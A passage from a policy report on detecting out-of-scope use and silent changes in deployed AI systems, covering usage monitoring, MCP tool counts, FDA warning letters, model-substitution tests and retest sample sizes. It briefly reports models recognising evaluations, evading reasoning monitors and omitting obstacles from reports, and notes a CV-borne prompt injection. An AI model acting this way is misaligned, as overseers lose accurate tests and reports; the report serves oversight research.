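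When the researchers reported the problem, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. It also had privacy specialists at Imperial College London examine the results of its 2026 pilot. In two weeks, they could not identify any users, although they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic considers an attack with planted conversations possible but extremely difficult, because it announces the sampling period only after a study and the planted conversations would have to be randomly selected from a very large volume of traffic.

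Annamalai and colleagues are not convinced, arguing that outside researchers or their acquaintances might know a study's design in advance, and that an audit should assume a stronger attacker. The two results are compatible because the Imperial team examined data Anthropic had already produced, while the attack involved tampering with the data beforehand. The audit is good evidence about that release but weaker evidence about a programme with many more outside researchers.

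Annamalai and colleagues favour formal privacy guarantees, which mathematically limit how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Tamkin and colleagues found these hard to apply because Clio produces detailed written descriptions. But a monitor for changes of purpose could work with much less detail. The hiring vendor could label each request as it arrived, keep only monthly totals for summarising, drafting and ranking, and add a little random noise to them. An error of a few requests would hardly matter in a total of 300 rankings. Customers with zero-retention contracts might also accept this, but their contracts would have to allow it.

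However, totals cannot show whether an alarm is correct. Someone would still have to ask the customer or read some of the requests, and in the example of 100,000 customers, four-fifths of those investigated would have changed nothing. The vendor could limit the intrusion by asking the employer first and reading individual records only if the answer did not explain the totals.

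## What can regulators and researchers see without the developer's records?

Outsiders seldom get to read a company's usage records, but they can learn about AI products in other ways. Programmers publish the connectors that let agents use email or payment services, vendors advertise what their products do, and anyone with an account can ask a product questions. Regulators and researchers have learned a fair amount from these sources about what systems can do and what companies say they are for, but much less about how any particular customer uses them.

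### Counting the tools that agents can use

The largest outside study so far is a March 2026 paper by Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute. It relies on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024 for connecting AI agents to other software. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools in a standard format. For example, a calendar server might offer one tool that lists appointments and another that creates them.

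Many programmers publish their MCP servers, so Stein could collect them without any company's permission. Most came from GitHub, where Stein searched for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star. Another 2,437 came from Smithery, a public registry. Stein then removed duplicates, unstarred projects and entries that a language model judged not to be working servers, which reduced 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

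The language model then labelled each tool as perception, reasoning or action. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning checked samples of 100 and agreed with 81% of these labels. They agreed 72% of the time on whether a server was narrow (such as a link to one payment service) or general (such as control of a web browser).

Stein estimated use from monthly download figures for 3,854 of the servers, taken from NPM and PyPI, the standard registries for JavaScript and Python software. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65%. Among servers published by registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%. Tools for operating a browser or a whole computer accounted for much of the increase.

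This is good evidence that people are giving agents more power to change things, and a regulator could not have got it from any one developer. But it provides little evidence about recruitment, because software development and other IT work accounted for 90% of server downloads. The category that includes human resources and education had 201 servers and less than 1% of downloads.

### What a download cannot show

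A download shows only that somebody installed a server. An engineer might install a calendar server, try it once and delete it, while a single copy at a large employer might handle thousands of requests. Downloads can also overstate interest, because a company that sets up a new virtual machine for each job may download the same server every time.

The figures for individual tools are even less direct. Stein counts each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. If an employer installs the calendar server but only lets its assistant read appointments, the download still adds as much to the count for action as to the count for perception. The rise to 65% therefore describes the tools people made available to their agents, not how often the agents used them.

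The study also records each server's tools only once, in October 2025 for older servers and in February 2026 for newer ones. Suppose the calendar server could only read appointments when it was released, and its programmers added a tool for sending invitations six months later. That kind of change might call for a reassessment, but the study's data would show the server as able to send invitations from the start.

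The libraries' download data omits many installations, including copies that a company stores internally, servers that run remotely, and the ready-made connectors that chatbot companies build into their products. A vendor that added calendar access to its hiring assistant would probably host the connection itself, so there would be no download to count.

Downloads do not identify the system that received the tool, which is the biggest gap for a regulator. PyPI's data give a country, based on internet addresses, for some downloads. About half were in the United States, although the paper's figures vary between 50% and 57%. Nothing links a download to an employer or to a product that has been cleared or exempted as a narrow system.

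Smithery counts uses as well as listing servers, so Stein could check the download figures for one source of bias. IT tools made up about 80% of uses on Smithery, compared with 90% of downloads from the two libraries, so the download figures somewhat overrepresent programmers. Stein thinks these figures may mostly show what developers are trying out.

The method may also become less informative. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose, but an agent with a browser could book an interview, look up an applicant's social media or submit a rejection. General tools such as browsers grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, so Stein suggests tracking published skills as well. Agents may also write more of their own tools. The share of new servers with signs of AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. If agents start to build tools privately as needed, public repositories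 will no longer show what agents can do.

### A trial with UK financial authorities

The AI Security Institute applied the method in a collaboration with the Bank of England. Financial regulators worry that agents might make payments on a large scale, especially in cryptocurrencies, where supervision is weaker and mistakes are harder to reverse. The study therefore rated servers by payment autonomy. The levels, from lowest to highest, are having no payment function, only displaying information such as past payments, creating a payment request, paying through a service such as PayPal, and transferring money directly.

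Stein reports that the number of servers able to make payments rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The total number of public tools grew about 36-fold over the same period, which suggests that payment servers may only have kept pace with public tools overall. The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools. The Bank can conclude that agents have many more ways to pay than they did a year earlier, but not that programmers are turning to payments in particular or that agents have moved much money.

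The main advantage of tracking public servers is speed. A programmer published an unofficial server for Google Calendar in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a calendar connection to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. A server for the Coinbase cryptocurrency wallet appeared on GitHub in January 2025, and an official one followed in April. Surveys of regulated firms are more precise, but they can lag by months or a year, according to Stein's comparison of methods.

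Stein recommends using tool counts for early scanning, followed by interviews and requests for usage data once there is something specific to ask about. Stein says little about what the financial authorities did with the results. An employment regulator could follow the same order. If the counts showed that tools for rejecting applicants were spreading, it could ask vendors of supposedly narrow CV summarisers whether they had connected one to their products.

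### When a company advertises the new use

Advertising is better evidence about a particular system, because it names the product and the company. The FDA regularly compares what medical device companies say in public with what it has allowed them to sell. Three of its warning letters show how it does this when software moves beyond its original category.

The first went to iRhythm, which makes a patch that records a patient's heartbeat for up to two weeks while software looks for irregular rhythms. The FDA had cleared the patch through 510(k), the usual route to market for medium-risk devices, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The clearance covered long-term monitoring of patients who were not critically ill and did not need real-time monitoring. In *iRhythm Technologies, Inc* (2023), the FDA objected that the company was promoting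 the patch for "near real-time monitoring" of "high-risk patients". Such patients may need treatment within minutes, so a delay that was acceptable in the assessed use could kill them.

The FDA inspected iRhythm in July and August 2022 and was still checking its website in February 2023. The company's advertising was public, but the inspection also revealed that iRhythm had changed the patch's hardware and adjusted an algorithm without a new clearance. The algorithm change dated from September 2019, so it had gone unchallenged for almost three years. iRhythm kept the patch on the market and applied for the missing clearances. MedTech Dive reported in 2024 that the FDA had cleared the earlier design changes, and shortly afterwards reported a second clearance that also covered new labelling.

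Exer Labs had no clearance. It relied on an exemption for equipment that measures exercise, such as a patient's range of motion during rehabilitation. The FDA's *Exer Labs, Inc* (2025) quotes the company's website, which offered to "Diagnose and Treat" disorders of the muscles and joints with AI, and to screen patients with Parkinson's disease. The FDA concluded that this was a new intended use outside the exemption. It had also inspected the company in October 2024 and found that it had no procedure for handling complaints, so the company might not have investigated a doctor's report of a wrong result.

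In its letter, the FDA asked Exer Labs to stop selling the product for those uses and said it would have to inspect the company again. Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2025) describes a similar letter to SeniorLife, whose app relied on the same exemption even though it was marketed as able to "pre-diagnose" conditions including Alzheimer's disease. That letter also followed an inspection, according to the FDA's *SeniorLife Technologies, Inc* (2025).

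WHOOP, which makes fitness bands, introduced a feature that gave users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. The company argued that its product was not a medical device, because US law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA replied in *WHOOP, Inc* (2025) that such an estimate is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, regardless of disclaimers. It cited the colour-coded gauge that showed users a target range, and evidence that some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

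The FDA based the letter on WHOOP's website, a company article, two meetings in May 2025 and the company's written reply. It did not say what first drew its attention to the feature or where the evidence about users came from. That evidence is unusual because the other two letters rest on what the companies said and did. In August, Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported that WHOOP would not disable the feature.

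The FDA then updated its guidance on low-risk wellness products on 6 January 2026. SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* reports that blood pressure readings no longer have to count as medical devices if people use them only for wellness. The agency closed the case in June. The FDA's *WHOOP, Inc* (2026) states that the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against the feature "as modified", and that this does not cover further modifications. *FDA drops Whoop warning letter over blood pressure feature* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the company's changes satisfied the requirements. The FDA cited both the changes and the new guidance, so it is hard to tell whether the original feature would have passed under the new policy.

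The WHOOP case complicates the idea of a fixed trigger for reassessment. In the FDA's view, the product went beyond its category in 2025. Eleven months later, a modified version was acceptable, partly because the category had expanded. An assessed baseline therefore needs to record both the state of the product and the version of the rules the assessor applied.

These cases support reading companies' public claims as an easy first check. A vendor that wants customers to buy a product for a new purpose usually has to advertise that purpose, and regulators can read the advertising too. But regulators and researchers can't tell from the letters how often this check works, because nobody knows how many companies changed their products without advertising it. Inspectors discovered iRhythm's adjusted algorithm only by going through the company's documents. Advertising also doesn't reveal changes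 in how customers use a product. For example, a vendor's website will stay the same if recruiters start ranking applicants with a tool sold only for summaries.

A regulator also needs something to compare the claims with. The FDA can look up the clearance or exemption under which a company has listed its device. For narrow AI systems in Europe, the nearest equivalent would be the EU's register of exempted systems.

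### Testing a product from outside

Outsiders can also test whether a general-purpose product will do work that would normally require clearance. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested GPT-4 and Llama 3 this way. Under US law, software that advises doctors can avoid regulation as a device if, among other things, the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. The FDA's guidance at the time was that doctors could not realistically do this in an emergency, or when the software gave a specific instruction instead of options.

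The researchers told the models to keep to the criteria for unregulated software, and in some tests added examples of acceptable answers. They then described patients who needed either preventive care or urgent treatment. On preventive care, all the final answers met the criteria. In the emergencies, 100% of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama 3's were device-like, for example recommending a particular diagnosis or treatment. A "desert island" prompt, designed to draw out device-like advice, did so in 80% of GPT-4's answers and 68% of Llama 3's.

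In the experiment, these models went beyond their limited purpose even though their written instructions spelled out the limits. A company that defines its product's assessed use in a system prompt should therefore test whether the product stays within that use. Both models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products.

The researchers wrote all the questions, and no doctor or patient acted on the answers, so the experiment does not show that anyone used a chatbot this way. Learning how many people ask for such advice, and how many follow it, would require a survey or the developers' records. The term "device-like" also describes only the output and does not settle the product's legal status, which in the United States depends on its intended use. But the FDA can infer intended use from a product's design as well as from what its maker says, as it did with WHOOP's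 gauge, so such a test could at least support an investigation.

An inspector could test the hiring assistant just as easily, by uploading five invented CVs and asking for the best candidate. If the assistant picked one, the inspector would know that the vendor had not blocked ranking, and could ask why the assessment did not cover it. If it refused, a recruiter might still get a ranking by wording the request differently. Repeating a fixed set of questions over time could also help detect an unannounced change of model. But many business products have no public trial version, and a vendor that gives an inspector a special account could configure it more strictly than its customers' accounts.

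### Identifiers for agents

None of these methods would reveal that another company's agent had started calling the hiring assistant. Agent identifiers, which are labels or credentials that an agent presents when it contacts another system, are meant to help with this. The simplest ones show that the caller is an agent and name the product. Researchers have proposed fuller versions that would also point to information such as who deployed the agent and which model it runs on. With one of these, the vendor of the hiring assistant could see that a staffing agent was now requesting the summaries, and ask whether a recruiter still read them.

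AI agents identify themselves to websites inconsistently. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that seven have both a published, stable user-agent string (the text a program sends to identify itself to a website) and published internet addresses. Six send a string resembling the Chrome browser's, so their visits look like a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a website use a public key to verify that a request came from it.

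A signature is much harder to fake than a user-agent string, which any programmer can copy. But it identifies the product, not the employer behind the request, and it does not show whether the agent is scheduling interviews or turning people down. The evidence is also in the logs of the hiring vendor that receives the request, so a regulator would learn of the connection only if the vendor checked those logs and reported what it found.

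Companies have reasons to leave identifiers out, since a website can block an agent it recognises. Staufer and colleagues note that Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself. While identifiers remain voluntary, a request without one could come from a person or from an agent whose developer chose to omit it. Identifiers would be more useful in high-risk settings if systems such as the hiring assistant refused automated requests that lacked one, but those systems would then need a way to recognise agents disguised as people.

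### What the AI Agent Index covers

The index records 45 pieces of information about each agent, including its tools, its level of autonomy, when it asks for approval and how its developer has tested it. If researchers repeated it with the same questions, it could show that a product had gained new tools or stopped asking for approval. It is already used as a public reference, and the latest edition describes agents as of 31 December 2025. But the selection criteria and the questions both changed after the 2024 edition, so differences between the two editions could come from the new method as well as from changes in the agents.

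The index also depends on what companies publish. Staufer and colleagues read documents and tried some demonstrations, but ran no experiments on the agents' behaviour. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries, and only four agents had safety documents about the agent itself rather than the underlying model. Only four of the 30 companies asked to check the entries sent substantive comments. A regulator who wanted a baseline for one of these agents would often find the relevant entry blank.

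The index excludes agents built for a single field and agents that companies use only internally, so it would not include the hiring assistant. It could still help an employment regulator decide where to look, since 11 of the 30 agents are advertised as automating business work in areas such as human resources, sales and IT.

It cannot show how customers have set these products up. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets businesses build their own agents. By default, these agents ask for approval before acting, but a customer can change this and have an agent start automatically when certain data change.

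### Tracing modified open-weight models

When a vendor downloads an open-weight model and trains it further, methods for tracing a model's descendants could show that the component inside the vendor's product has changed and which published model the new one came from. An assessor could then look up the parent model's known weaknesses and check whether the modified version still has the parent's safeguards.

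The simplest method is to read what uploaders declare about their models. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, lets uploaders name the model they started from, and researchers have used these declarations to draw family trees covering a large part of the site. The method is in everyday use, but the declarations are voluntary and cover only models that someone has uploaded.

Researchers can also test whether one model was derived from another without relying on anyone's honesty. If they have both models' trained parameters, they can check whether these are more alike than separate training would produce. If they can only send a model questions, they can compare its answers with those of models it may have been derived from. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tested the second approach on more than 600 models with up to 4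 billion parameters. The method identified 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct.

These results are encouraging, but the models were far smaller than today's leading ones, and the method is still mainly a research tool. In a commercial product, a long system prompt and output filters could disguise the similarities. The tester also has to include the true parent among the candidates. And a match would show only where a model came from. An employer could download a model, train it on past hiring decisions and run it on its own machines to rank applicants. An outsider could not test that model without access to those machines.

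## Can a capability change be detected without repeating the assessment?

A full assessment of the hiring assistant covers its errors, its treatment of different groups, its security and the recruiters' role. The vendor can't repeat all of that whenever something might have changed, so it needs easier checks to help it decide when a new assessment is worthwhile. The easiest is to compare written descriptions of the system. The vendor can also compare the model's answers over time, or repeat a small part of the original test.

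### A signed record of the configuration

At the time of the assessment, the vendor writes down the model's version name, the system prompt, the settings for randomness and answer length, the documents the assistant can search, every tool, and what each tool may do without approval. A program turns each item into a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters a single letter. The assessor signs the list with a cryptographic key so nobody can change it later without being detected. Whenever an engineer releases an update or an administrator changes a permission, the program makes a new list and compares it with the signed one. This takes less than a second and needs no test questions.

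The method works well for the hiring assistant's email and calendar access. The new list would show that "read appointments" had become "read appointments and send invitations". The vendor and the employer would each have to sign their own part, because the vendor writes the system prompt and the employer's administrator may grant the permissions.

A permission in the record is reliable only if ordinary software enforces it. Nannini and colleagues list using controls outside the generative model to limit an agent's privileges among the cybersecurity problems specific to agents. The record can leave out email access if the mail server rejects the assistant's requests. It should still list email access if only the system prompt forbids sending emails, because a hidden instruction in a CV might override the prompt.

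A configuration record like this could have caught some real failures. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or a bad update changed the system prompt of the chatbot Grok for X users. An automatic comparison inside the company would have shown that the prompt no longer matched the approved one. The paper also describes infrastructure faults at Anthropic that degraded up to 16% of requests to one Claude model and went unnoticed for weeks. A configuration record would probably have missed those faults, since nobody had deliberately changed the model.

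The main weakness is that the hiring assistant's model runs on another company's servers, so the vendor can record only the name the developer gives the model. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API. All nine use version labels, but only five document a fixed version that customers can select, and only two publish a list of which version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months, so a vendor that recorded only that name would have seen no change.

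Choosing a fixed version helps, but the vendor still has to trust that the label is accurate. Abraham and Bucknall found no company that lets an outsider verify that the model answering a request is the one in the published safety evaluation. The same model can also behave differently on different hosts. Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not have, and of the seven hosting companies in the study, only Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Another host, Replicate, labels each deployment with a hash of its contents, so stronger records are technically possible. One person scored all the companies and a co-author audited the evidence, so some individual scores are debatable, but the lack of outside verification was consistent across companies.

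| Change | Does the vendor's record show it? |
|---|---|
| The vendor selects a newer model | Yes |
| An engineer rewrites the system prompt | Yes |
| An administrator lets the assistant send email | Yes, if the employer's part covers permissions |
| A tool's supplier adds a function on its own server | Only if the program fetches the tool's description again |
| The developer points a general model name to a new version | No |
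| The developer alters a filter or the numerical precision | No |
| Recruiters start asking for rankings | No |

### The first tests for silent changes

The vendor can find changes that the record misses by sending the model the same questions at different times and comparing the answers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou popularized this method in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether 1,000 numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four, because the June version mostly did not follow the request to reason step by step.

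The first version of the paper tested only prime numbers, and *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the paper had measured behaviour, not capability. A model may be able to do something and still not do it in response to a particular prompt. When the critics added 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so neither was really checking whether a number was prime.

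Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers of their own, and the fall remained. The two results are compatible because the critics had left out every number with a factor below 30, whereas the revised paper drew composites at random, so about half were even and easy to recognise, and the March version could spot the easy ones. The critics are still right that a lower score does not prove a lost ability, but this is less reassuring for a company whose product depends on the answers. If a new version does not follow the instruction to list every qualification, the summaries get worse whether or not the model could have listed them.

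OpenAI had labelled the two versions, so the study did not detect a hidden change. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test for hidden changes. It collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from both an API and a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets differ more than chance would explain. In simulations, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting an altered model. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar each. Some services' answers differed more from those of Meta's original than a different model's would have.

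### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

A one-dollar test is cheap for a single audit but becomes expensive when run every hour on hundreds of services. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper method, which sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. The method uses the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens, which some APIs return with the reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly from request to request, so the method compares their averages. It can detect a single step of further training.

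The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. Their method scored 0.915 and cost $0.14 a year for hourly checks, compared with 0.670 and $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. They then monitored 189 services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, almost all in open-weight models, but nobody confirmed them. Two of the companies they contacted refused to give details, although one added that it makes changes regularly.

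Only 23% of the reachable services supplied word probabilities. The 2026 method by Chauvin and colleagues needs only the text. It uses prompts for which two possible first words are almost equally likely, so a tiny change in the model is enough to favor one of them. At the lowest randomness setting, an unchanged model keeps alternating between the two words, while a changed one tends to settle on one. The method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, and the researchers found suitable prompts for 78% of 131 services. In 23 days of monitoring 53 services, they identified eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, showing that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one.

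*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies the model behind an agent by which tool it picks when several would do the job equally well, such as three calendar tools with different names. With 20 such situations and 50 attempts at each, the test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 small open-weight models. It also distinguished nine OpenAI models from each other. When the researchers added a system prompt without changing the model, the test wrongly reported a different model in 7% of cases, compared with 67% for the test by Gao and colleagues and 53% for the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025).

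That stability is useful when a vendor suspects that a reseller has substituted a cheaper model, because a harmless hidden prompt is less likely to cause a false accusation. It is a drawback when the vendor wants to know whether its assessment still applies, since a new hidden prompt is a change it should know about. The vendor could run a more sensitive test continuously, then use tool choices to judge whether the model itself had changed.

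### One test, step by step

Models asked to choose at random favour some options, and their favourites differ from model to model. The test in Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, relies on these differences.

1. The tester writes five questions with a few possible answers each, such as "Choose blue, green or red at random".
2. The tester asks a trusted copy of the model each question 1,000 times and stores the counts. Suppose it answers blue 600 times, green 300 times and red 100 times.
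3. Later, the tester asks the service under examination each question 50 times with the same settings. Suppose it answers blue 18 times, green 26 times and red 6 times.
4. The tester works out what to expect if both sets came from the same model. Of all 1,050 answers, 618 were blue, 326 green and 106 red, so 50 answers should include about 29 blue, 16 green and 5 red.
5. For each count, the tester squares the difference between the actual and expected numbers, divides by the expected number, and adds up the results for both sets. The total here is about 12.3. With three possible answers, a total at least that high would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time, which is the p-value for this question.
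6. The tester combines the five p-values with a formula that gives most weight to the smallest. If the other four were an unremarkable 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.80, the combined p-value would be about 0.011. That is below the usual limit of 0.05, so the test reports a difference.

Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ordered pairs of 16 current models and found very strong evidence of substitution in most cases. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time with 250 requests. Each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus at most $0.96 to build the stored reference.

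| Method | What the tester needs | Cost | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answers, Gao and colleagues | Text and a trusted reference | Under $1 per audit | Median detection rate 77.4% |
| Token probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues | Probabilities for one token | $0.14 a year, hourly | AUC 0.915 |
| Nearly tied words, Chauvin and colleagues | The first word of each answer | $2.20 a year, hourly | AUC 0.9 |
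| Tool choices, Wang and colleagues | Tool calls and a trusted reference | 1,000 requests per service | All 630 pairs told apart |
| Multiple choice, Miao and colleagues | Text and a trusted reference | Up to $0.048 per audit | Over 99.5% correct for four models |

The results are not directly comparable, because telling two different models apart is much easier than detecting a little extra training in one. The tests of small changes also used models with at most 9 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading models.

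### What an alarm leaves open

None of these tests shows what has changed. Miao and colleagues point out that their method cannot distinguish a substituted model from the same model with an added tool, document search or hidden prompt. The probability method also reacts to new hardware. An alarm therefore gives the vendor a reason to ask the developer what changed, but the developer may not answer.

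False alarms also add up, as they do in usage monitoring. At a 5% false alarm rate, 30 independent daily tests of an unchanged model have a 79% chance of producing at least one. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this by using statistics that accumulate evidence over time and remain valid however often the tester checks them. A vendor could also wait for several alarms in a row, but it would then detect real changes later.

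The tests work best when nobody is trying to defeat them. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites an earlier comparison which concluded that software-only tests are unreliable against subtle substitutions. The newer methods are much more sensitive, but a company that recognised the test questions could treat them differently from other requests. Contracts can also limit testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies' terms restrict either benchmarking or competitive use in ways that could cover it. They propose a legal safe harbour for researchers and auditors who test in good faith.

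### How many test items a retest needs

A model that starts to choose green over blue may still summarise CVs just as well as before. To check whether it does, the vendor has to repeat part of the original test. Suppose each test item is a CV with a known list of qualifications, and the model succeeds if its summary includes all of them. The old version succeeds on 60% of items, and the vendor wants to know whether a new version succeeds on 70%.

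The vendor has to choose two error rates. At 5% significance, it accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. At 80% power, it has an 80% chance of finding a real difference of the size it cares about. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve, and a standard approximation gives the number of items:

items per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.30) ÷ (0.70 − 0.60)²

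This comes to 7.84 × 0.45 ÷ 0.01, or about 350 items for each version. The number depends mostly on the size of the difference:

| Old rate | New rate | Items per version |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | about 80 |
| 60% | 70% | about 350 |
| 60% | 65% | about 1,470 |
| 2% | 4% | about 1,140 |

The last row could describe summaries that leave out an important qualification. An increase from 2% to 4% doubles the number of applicants harmed, but a vendor that tested 100 CVs would expect to see two bad summaries before the change and four after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A test that finds no significant difference therefore doesn't show that the versions are equally good. Even a test with 350 items would miss one in five real changes from 60% to 70%.

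The vendor needs fewer CVs if it gives both versions the same ones and looks only at those where one version succeeds and the other fails. If the new version succeeds where the old one failed on 15% of the CVs, and fails where the old one succeeded on 5%, about 155 CVs are enough to detect the same ten-point improvement. This is a good reason to keep the test items and individual results in the assessed baseline, not only the final percentages.

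An overall score can also hide a serious change for a small group. If disabled applicants make up a tenth of the test CVs and their success rate falls by 20 points, the overall rate falls by only two. A set of 350 CVs would include only 35 from disabled applicants, too few to detect the fall reliably. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026), an exploratory study of several model versions, found that tests aimed at specific risks can reveal failures that overall scores miss. It recommends writing down in advance how the model may behave, and blocking any update that fails the relevant tests. The vendor can block an update when it chooses the date of the switch. If the developer changes the model silently, recruiters are already using the new version by the time the test starts.

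Abraham and Bucknall suggest basing the provider's response on the kind of change. A change to a component, such as the system prompt or a tool, would require the provider to log and disclose it. A measurable shift in answers would require new documentation. A large enough change in capability or in how often the model refuses dangerous requests would require a full evaluation. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations. Abraham and Bucknall also recommend changing the test questions or keeping some of them secret, because companies might tune their systems to the test. For the hiring assistant, a small retest whenever the answers shifted would make sense, because new documentation alone would not show whether the summaries had got worse.

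### More capability from the same model

The API tests all examine only the model and miss the software the vendor has built around it, which is a large gap. That software can give a calculator to a model that is bad at arithmetic, let one that forgets earlier steps keep notes, or let a model try a task several times. If a model solves a task 30% of the time, five independent attempts will include at least one correct answer 83% of the time. If the software can also reliably recognise the correct answer, for example by running code to see whether it works, the system's success rate rises from 30% to 83% with no change to the model's parameters.

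The best-known early attempt to compare such gains is *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, published by Tom Davidson and colleagues in 2023. They reviewed published results on tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and generating better training data. For each technique, they estimated how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold one. Where a technique needed further training, that training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original. The estimates are rough, because the researchers ran no experiments of their own and each technique helps with different tasks, but they suggest how much a model can improve without crossing a threshold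 based on training compute.

The prime number study measured the effect of a prompt change on each version of GPT-4 separately. Asking the March version to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but the same request raised the June version's accuracy by only 0.1 points. The vendor therefore can't measure a prompt's benefit once and assume it will carry over to the next model.

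One example concerns behaviour more than ability. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the two new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor in two of its tests. Adding instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. A customer using the same models without those instructions could therefore have a less honest system than Codex users have.

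The configuration record would show the new prompt, tool or number of attempts, but not how much the change helped. To measure that, the vendor has to test the complete assistant with the tools and permissions that recruiters will use. If it later adds a tool, it should repeat at least the tests of tasks that the tool could make easier, including tasks outside the assessed use. For example, a web search tool might barely improve summaries but make it much easier to find an applicant's social media.

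### Results that go out of date

A test can quickly become too easy for new models. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. For the best models it was about an hour in March 2025, and METR has found that it grows exponentially. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier.

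These figures describe successive models on mostly software tasks. A fixed model does not improve just because its competitors do, and nobody has shown that CV summaries improve at the same pace. But a vendor that switches to the newest model once a year may be installing a component with abilities that the original assessors had no reason to test. The vendor's test can also become too easy. If the old and new versions both succeed on 99% of items, the vendor can learn little about the difference between them without writing harder items. It also has to run the old version on those items, which is possible only while the developer still offers that version.

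### Models that perform differently in tests

A retest is reliable only if the model performs as well in the test as it does in deployment, but its performance may depend on how the prompt describes the task. Suppose the assistant succeeds on 70% of CVs when the prompt says that a recruiter will read the summary, and on 60% when the prompt presents the work as a test. A vendor that used only the second prompt might underestimate the assistant's capability.

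By the formula above, the vendor would need about 350 CVs under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. The vendor could more easily avoid the problem by describing the work in the test the way recruiters will describe it in their requests.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, and warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, reports that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A good result from such a model is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use, and comparing two versions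 is harder if one recognises the test more often.

The configuration record does not have this problem, because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. For the retest, the vendor can build items from real applications, with the applicants' permission and their names removed, and run them through the normal product instead of a special test account. It can also have people check a random sample of the summaries recruiters receive. If the assistant leaves out qualifications in 2% of test summaries and 6% of real ones, the vendor should stop relying on the test until it knows why.

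## Do incident reports reveal out-of-scope use in time?

An incident report starts when somebody notices that a patient, a driver or a job applicant has been harmed and traces the harm back to an AI system. This is usually slower than monitoring usage records, but people outside the developer can do it, and they can see what happened after the system gave its answer. A report can also reveal that a system was being used for work nobody had assessed, if its writer records how the system was used as well as the harm.

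### What a report has to contain

Suppose a rejected applicant complains that the hiring assistant put everyone with a career break at the bottom of a shortlist. To tell whether the assistant had drifted beyond its assessed use, an investigator would need five pieces of information:

- The assessed use, which was to write summaries for recruiters who judge the candidates themselves.
- The actual use at the time, which was ranking.
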